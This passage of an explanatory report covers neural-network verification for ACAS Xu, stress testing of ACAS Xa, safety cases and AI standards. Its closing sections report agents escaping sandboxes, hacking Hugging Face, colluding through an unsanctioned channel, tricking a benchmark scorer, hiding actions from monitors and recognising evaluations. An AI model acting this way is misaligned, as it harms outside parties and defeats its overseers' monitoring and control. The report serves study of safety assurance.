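| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
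| 10 | In another set of situations with a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

Two properties failed. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of property 2 were later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That reason is plausible, but it was given after the result. An assessor who sees a violation reclassified in this way should ask who decided and on what grounds. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the table. Engineers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

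Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points in one network. At one point, no change of up to 0.025 in each input altered the advice, but at least one change of up to 0.05 did. At another point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so a result of "held" in the table is slightly weaker than a strict proof.

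The networks became a standard test for later verifiers. Ladner and colleagues still include them in VNN-COMP 2026, with 186 pairs of a network and a property.

### Working backwards from a collision

Even a strict proof of all ten properties would cover only one run of a network at a time. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, the drone turns, and the turn changes the next network's input. Closed-loop verification analyzes this whole loop.

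Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made assumptions that favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range, and ends in failure if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

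The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run. Each grid cell then needs only one run per network, whatever the network's size or design. The analysis works backwards from collisions, which avoids checking every possible flight.

For example, suppose a robot is approaching a wall. It moves 10 metres in each second in which its controller chooses "go", stays where it is on "stop", and crashes if it comes within 5 metres of the wall. If it crashes after a "go", it was between 10 and 15 metres away a second earlier. With cells of 5 metres, the controller treats every position in that range as 12.5 metres, so running it once shows what it chooses throughout the range. If it chooses "stop", the robot can't reach the crash from there. If it chooses "go", the analysis steps back to positions between 20 and 25 metres away and repeats the check. If the analysis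 gets back to a position where the robot might start, it has found a route to a crash.

Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts. Once the turn rate is fixed, one second of flight is a linear operation that a program can reverse exactly. Starting from each part, the program computes where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, keeps only the cells in which a network would have given the necessary advice, and repeats. If no cells are left, no encounter leads to that part.

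If the program does get back to a starting state, it replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process must end with either a proof of safety for some rounded version or a collision in the original system.

### The collisions it found

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for all permitted speeds, which are 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. With the original networks too, the program usually took less than a minute to find encounters that ended in near collisions.

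In one encounter, the drone flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other about 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding "do not turn" as a possible advisory. The direction of the turn also seems to have contributed. Given the published positions and speeds, a continuous weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart under the same ideal assumptions.

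A second encounter is more worrying because the system created the danger. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving away from the intruder's path. Their positions and speeds imply that they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned. The system advised a right turn, which eventually brought the drone back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other.

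In another encounter, which lasted 159 seconds and involved an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" and a near collision followed. The switch occurred at a jump in the angle that gives the networks the direction to the intruder. This angle ranges from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when an intruder directly behind the drone drifts from one side to the other, although the real direction has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. Designers could remove it by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle.

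These results apply to the networks. They do not establish whether the original table would have given the same bad advice.

### A proof for fast drones

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This time the program proved that no encounter leads to a near collision. It checked 3.7 million parts of the collision set in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

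The proof covers every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a system that rounds its inputs. An operator who wanted to rely on it would have to add the same rounding to the drone's software. The limit on the drone's speed also matters. The rounded system failed for drones at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid revealed a near collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The aircraft ended 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit.

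The program also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second can cross a 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. The proof covers every starting distance beyond the system's range, so a slightly earlier or later version of the same encounter would usually put a check inside the zone, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

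The collisions are more serious because the system failed even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. Those assumptions also make the proof less useful, since real sensors have errors and real intruders turn.

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier used 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler collision avoidance system with fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran's proof that a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks was safe at the same speeds took about a minute, or roughly two hours of processor time if all 128 virtual processors were busy. Julian and Kochenderfer's method works forwards and overestimates where the aircraft could go, so the collisions it reports may not be real. However, it can allow for sensor errors and delays in the pilot's response, which Bak and Tran left out.

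### What random simulation would have found

The prototype's developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran simulated the same number under their own assumptions, drawing starting angles and speeds uniformly from the permitted ranges. They repeated this 100 times for each of two kinds of flight.

| Flight | Near collisions per 1.5 million runs, on average | Fastest drone in a near collision, all 150 million runs | Fastest drone in a near collision found by working backwards |
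|---|---|---|---|
| Level, same altitude | 17.07 | 452 feet per second | 882 feet per second |
| Changing altitude | 0.07 | 343 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

With changing altitude, a single batch of 1.5 million runs would have contained no near collision about 93% of the time. The level-flight failures were easier to find but were mostly of one kind. The drone flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear.)

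Neither average estimates the risk in real traffic, where some speeds and directions are more common than others. The developers' own simulations, which used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, gave a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that such a figure does not show whether the noise or the system caused the collisions.

They also criticise the usual measure of success, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents 100 and causes 5 does well by this measure. That may be acceptable, since no system can prevent every collision with a fast intruder that manoeuvres unpredictably. But the five it causes are the easiest to overlook in the total, and engineers may be able to remove them without losing any of the benefit.

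### Why the ten properties missed these collisions

Engineers had already defined the failure, a near mid-air collision, but did not know which flights led to one. They could not identify those flights from the ten properties, because each property covers only a small set of inputs and a single piece of advice.

Property 3 requires a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. At a combined speed of about 1,940 feet per second or more, the aircraft meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. Property 5 requires a strong right turn away from a nearby intruder. It covers distances of 250 to 400 feet with no vertical separation, which already count as a near collision.

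In the encounter where the system steered the drone into danger, the first bad advice came from the network for level flight with no earlier advisory. Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 to 6 for this network. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" at the distance and direction where the bad turn began, but only for intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the drone's. This intruder was flying in nearly the same direction as the drone.

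Wider input sets would only partly help. In that encounter, a few seconds of a weak right turn would have been harmless, but about 50 seconds of similar advice created the danger. Whether the first turn was wrong therefore depends on the drone's motion and on what the networks advise later. A requirement on a single output can't express this dependence unless engineers already know which states lead to a collision.

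Bak and Tran's program calculates those states. Because it follows the rounded system exactly, it could both find the collisions and prove that none occur at higher speeds.

The approach suits ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs and the assumed motion is simple. Dividing each input into ten steps gives a grid of 100,000 cells for five inputs and 10 billion for ten. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, far too many to divide into a grid this way.

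### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS Xa

Adaptive stress testing is a method for systems too complicated to analyse exactly. It searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xa, which is not a neural network. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see.

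The search treats the surroundings as an opponent that chooses disturbances, such as a turn by one of the pilots. At each step, the opponent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so likely disturbances reduce its total reward only slightly. At the end, it receives a fixed reward R if the aircraft nearly collide. Otherwise, its total reward falls by the distance by which they missed each other.

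For example, let R be 0 and suppose that an encounter has three disturbances.

| Probability of each disturbance | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Near collision | 3 × log 0.1 = −6.9 |
| 0.01 | Near collision | 3 × log 0.01 = −13.8 |
| 0.5 | Miss by 800 feet | 3 × log 0.5 − 800 = −802 |

The search ranks a near collision above a miss, and a likely near collision above an unlikely one. If it has found only misses, it uses the distance between the aircraft to choose which ones to build on.

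Lee and colleagues could not set the state of the compiled program directly, so their search controls the simulator's random number generator. For each second of flight, the search chooses a seed, which is a number that fixes what the generator produces. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure the search finds.

The search arranges the sequences in a tree, in which each branch is a choice of seed. From each point, it either tries a new seed or follows the known seed with the highest value of

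average total reward + c√(log N / n),

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried that seed, and c is 100 in these experiments. Suppose that one seed has an average of −300 after 20 tries and another has −320 after 2. Their values are about −261 and −196, so the search follows the second, which it knows less about. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it picks random seeds until the encounter ends and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

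A limit on new seeds stops the tree from growing too wide. After 100 visits to a point, the search may have tried only about 25 different seeds there, so it revisits each one often enough to estimate whether that seed is promising.

### Near collisions in two- and three-aircraft encounters

The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model learned from US radar data. They responded to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three. The sensors had no noise. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters.

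These shares are not failure rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one.

Most of the two-aircraft failures had a combination of causes. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft while both were turning towards each other. In other cases, a pilot first flew hard in the opposite direction to the advice. Lee and colleagues considered such events very rare in practice. Making the system warn earlier would prevent some of them but would also cause more needless alerts.

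The search's most important finding was a failure in encounters between three aircraft. Aircraft with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to decide which should climb and which should descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages. They then followed the same climb rate, gained no vertical separation and nearly collided.

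The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, so the search had found no new kind of failure. Rediscovering a real fault is still evidence that the search can find faults of that sort, much as finding a planted one would be. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The combined probability of the other failures could be much higher. The limit holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum. It also requires accurate models of everyone in the encounter, because a wrong model of pilots will make the wrong failure look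 most likely.

Lee and colleagues also used the search to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS. They ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that occurred with one system but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS Xa and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The 28 came from 10 of the starting positions and the 39 from 22.

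The difference agrees with large random simulations by other researchers, in which ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. But the 28 cases show a weakness that is not visible in those averages. ACAS Xa often warns later than TCAS. Warning later halved the number of alerts in one set of encounters, but it can leave the pilot too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

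## Combining proofs, searches and monitoring in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries developed the practice, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The person writing the case starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and records the assumptions behind the evidence. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, cites AMLAS, a method for building such cases for machine learning components. Zhou also cites researchers who want each case to state the uncertainty in the data and models, and to offset that uncertainty with redundancy, monitoring and fallback behaviour.

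### A safety case for a road-sign classifier

In a hypothetical driver-assistance system, one program finds road signs in the camera image and cuts out a 32 × 32 pixel picture of each, which a classifier then reads. The classifier has a known Lipschitz constant, so the car can compute a certified ℓ2 radius for every picture from a single run of the classifier. If the radius is below 0.5, the car treats the sign as unread, slows down and alerts the driver.

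The top claim is that the car fails to slow for at most 2 in 10,000 of the stop signs it locates in daylight on one country's roads. Three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a picture do not cause misreadings | A certified radius for every picture | Changes are at most 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm; the car runs the network and arithmetic that engineers analysed | Share of signs left unread; a check of the software version at every start |
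| The classifier misreads at most 1 stop sign in 10,000 | 30,000 random encounters without a misreading; a directed search over weather, light and damage | Test drives resemble customers' drives; encounters are independent; the labels are correct | Comparison with a map of stop signs; people label a random sample of pictures |
| If a stop sign goes unread, the car fails to slow at most 1 time in 1,000 | A proof that the software orders braking whenever a sign is unread; 3,000 trials without a failure | At most 4% of stop signs go unread; the trials used signs like those that go unread in traffic | A log of every unread sign and the car's speed afterwards |

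The car can fail to slow because it misreads a sign, with a probability of at most 0.0001, or because the sign goes unread and the fallback fails, with a probability of at most 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004. The sum is 1.4 in 10,000, which is within the top claim. But each test result has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both limits hold is only 90%. To get 95% for the pair, the team needs 97.5% for each, which takes about 37,000 encounters and 3,700 trials.

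The radius of 0.5 lets the team combine the certificate with the test drives. Suppose an attacker moves a picture by at most 0.25 and the car accepts the result. Every picture within 0.25 of the original is within 0.5 of the altered one, so it has the same class. The original therefore had the same reading and a certified radius of at least 0.25. Such an attacker can cause a misreading only if the classifier already misread the original with that radius. If the test drives count all such misreadings, including those of signs the car would have left unread, the limit of 1 in 10,000 also holds under attack. The attacker can still make the car leave a sign unread, so the fallback has to work under attack too.

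A change of 0.25, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, shifts each one by only slightly more than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. The certificate therefore covers faint tampering but not stickers or snow, which fall under the second claim. The directed search may find a dangerous situation that the random drives missed. For example, if low sun behind a sign causes a misreading once in 50,000 encounters, there is a 55% chance that 30,000 random encounters include no such case. The directed search does not, however, lower the limit of 1 in 10,000.

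### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Suppose that 3% of stop signs went unread in testing, and the safety argument's limit is 4%. If the whole fleet passes 10,000 stop signs a day, about 300 will normally go unread, and the count will rarely exceed 350 by chance. At 4%, it would average 400, so an alarm set at 350 would almost certainly go off on the first day. A rise in unread signs is a reason to investigate. This use of certificates fits a warning from Cullen and colleagues, who argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on.

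Misreadings do not show up in that count, so the operator also compares the readings with the map. At the claimed limit, the fleet would misread about one stop sign a day, so ten disagreements with the map in a day would be a clear warning. Because the map does not show temporary signs, people also label a random sample of pictures.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false even if no crash has occurred. The team should decide in advance how to respond, for example whether the operator will switch off sign reading in the affected region.

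### What each kind of evidence contributes

| Method | What must be assumed | What it covers | Cost | Form of the result | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic certificate | The verifier is sound; the specification matches the hazard | Every input in the stated set | From one run to hours per input; often some accuracy | Proof, counterexample or no answer | New weights, preprocessing or arithmetic |
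| Smoothing certificate | The noisy copies are independent; the deployed system uses the vote | Every input within the radius | Often 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input | A radius with a small error probability | A new classifier, noise level or preprocessing |
| Directed search | The simulator and failure test are accurate | Inputs that the generator can produce and the search reaches | From a few runs to many thousands | Failing inputs, or none within the budget | Any change to the system; a better search can overturn a null result |
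| Open-ended search | The judge can recognise bad behaviour that nobody listed | An unknown share of possible behaviour | Thousands of model calls, and people to review findings | Examples, sometimes of a new kind of failure | Any change to the model, its tools or its instructions |
| Random testing | Tests are independent and resemble use; the share of missed failures is known | The average over the tested conditions, not the worst case | About 3/p clean trials to show a rate below p | An upper limit on the failure rate | A new version or new conditions of use |

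The last column matters most for models that someone else hosts and, as Zhou warns, may update at any time. The buyer should therefore rerun a fixed set of tests regularly and treat an unexplained change in the results as a reason to renew the other evidence.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Random testing takes longer as the target failure rate falls, while the time needed for a proof does not depend on how rare the failures are. Suppose a simulated trial takes one second and certifying a property takes 200 hours. Showing that violations are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, or 50 minutes. Showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million takes over 800 hours. Under these assumptions, the proof is faster for any target below about 1 in 240,000. It also protects against an attacker who looks for the worst input.

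A 200-hour attempt to prove a property is wasted if the property is false, so engineers should first look for a counterexample, which a simple attack often finds quickly. Another certificate is also a poor use of time if it would remove only a small part of the risk. If pixel changes cause 1% of the expected misreadings and damaged signs cause 60%, engineers should spend the next hour searching for damage that confuses the classifier.

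A proof can make the remaining tests more informative. Suppose that engineers have proved that no failure occurs in a region that accounts for a share w of real use. They can then run all n random tests outside it. If none fails, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is

(1 − w)(1 − α^(1/n)).

With w = 0.8, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.06% instead of 0.30%. The operator has to monitor w, because the limit rises to 0.15% if only half of real use falls in the region. A few tests inside the region are still worthwhile, since a failure there would reveal a bug in the verifier or a false assumption.

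A directed search can skip a region of inputs that has already been proved safe. For example, Bak and Tran's proof for drones flying at 1,000 feet per second or more would exclude 18% of the permitted range of drone speeds from the search, provided the drone's software rounds its inputs as the proof requires.

Search findings can become specifications. Suppose a search finds a sticker that makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Retraining on pictures of that sticker may fix only that design. Engineers can instead require the classifier to read the sign correctly when any 4 × 4 block of pixels takes any colours. A 32 × 32 picture has 841 positions for the block, each with 48 free values, so the verifier must solve 841 problems per picture. At one second each, 500 pictures take about 117 hours. The proof then covers every sticker of that size, including designs the search never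 tried, but not larger stickers or two stickers at once.

If nobody can write such a rule, the finding can still become a test or a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this for a model that works autonomously for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The replay covered only a small set of known situations, so it is mainly a regression test. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

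### What rules and standards ask for

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Proof or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Names neither; Article 9 of the Act requires testing |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Voluntary standard | A method for choosing and applying formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness | Proof |
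| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification for road vehicles | An assurance argument for the AI system, with evidence from development and operation | Both can support the argument |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators in use | Both; it prescribes no single method |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024) | Guidance for aviation | Assurance of the learning process, including the trained model's stability and robustness | Both |

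Article 15 also requires developers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, to take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. It sets no minimum certified radius or maximum failure rate. Under Article 9, developers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand, so a certificate can supplement testing but not replace it.

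A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 15 does not apply directly to the road-sign classifier because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

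ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only document in the table devoted to formal methods. It describes how to do the analysis but sets no pass criterion, so a supplier who cites it should still state the property analysed, the input set and the result. ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. In 2023, it studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, using a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last. In November 2025, it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

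### The assumption that failed in the Hugging Face incident

Nobody can yet certify how a frontier language model will behave in open-ended use, so arguments for its safety rest on tests, containment and monitoring. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, over several days. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days working at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed computing environments, communicated through an unsanctioned channel and tried to trick the program that scored their results on a cybersecurity benchmark.

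The assumption that sandboxes would isolate the agents from one another and from outside systems was wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and trains frontier models without live internet access.

In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on the use of frontier models inside the company, which it considered the riskiest work. The hack came from a benchmark run instead. As in the UK institute's tests with live internet access, the benchmark score would not have revealed an attack on outsiders, and the runs were not independent because the agents were sharing what they found.

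### Safety cases for frontier training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

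OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check training tasks for opportunities to cheat, track whether models recognise tests, and block a run if the recognition rate passes a set threshold. They would have their own models attack the sandboxes and would store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

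All of this evidence about the model comes from tests and observation rather than proof. Proof could still help with containment, because a sandbox is ordinary software and engineers could verify parts of it regardless of what the model does.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that full adoption would be a great improvement but would not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, which can miss a risk nobody thought of. He would also treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help an assessor, because blocked attempts are near misses and may be common enough to count when successful ones are too rare.

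Later evidence shows that the monitors need testing too. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of agents tried to break out of the improved sandboxes and exposed flaws that OpenAI then fixed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

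In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. It hopes that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine claims that resemble the smaller claims in a safety case. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

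| Claim about subversion of the developer's intentions | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward it | A review of training tasks and rewards |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it | A search that finds nothing, with a measure of how good the search is |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Monitoring records, with an estimate of what the monitor misses |
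| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Tests with planted or deliberately induced cases |

The right-hand column is inferred from how such evidence works, not taken from Apollo's published plan. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

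The second and fourth claims are already harder to support. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's own report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Clean test results and clean monitoring records are therefore weaker evidence of safety for the newer model.

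On 1 December, OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a defined capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor the models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because the figures come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
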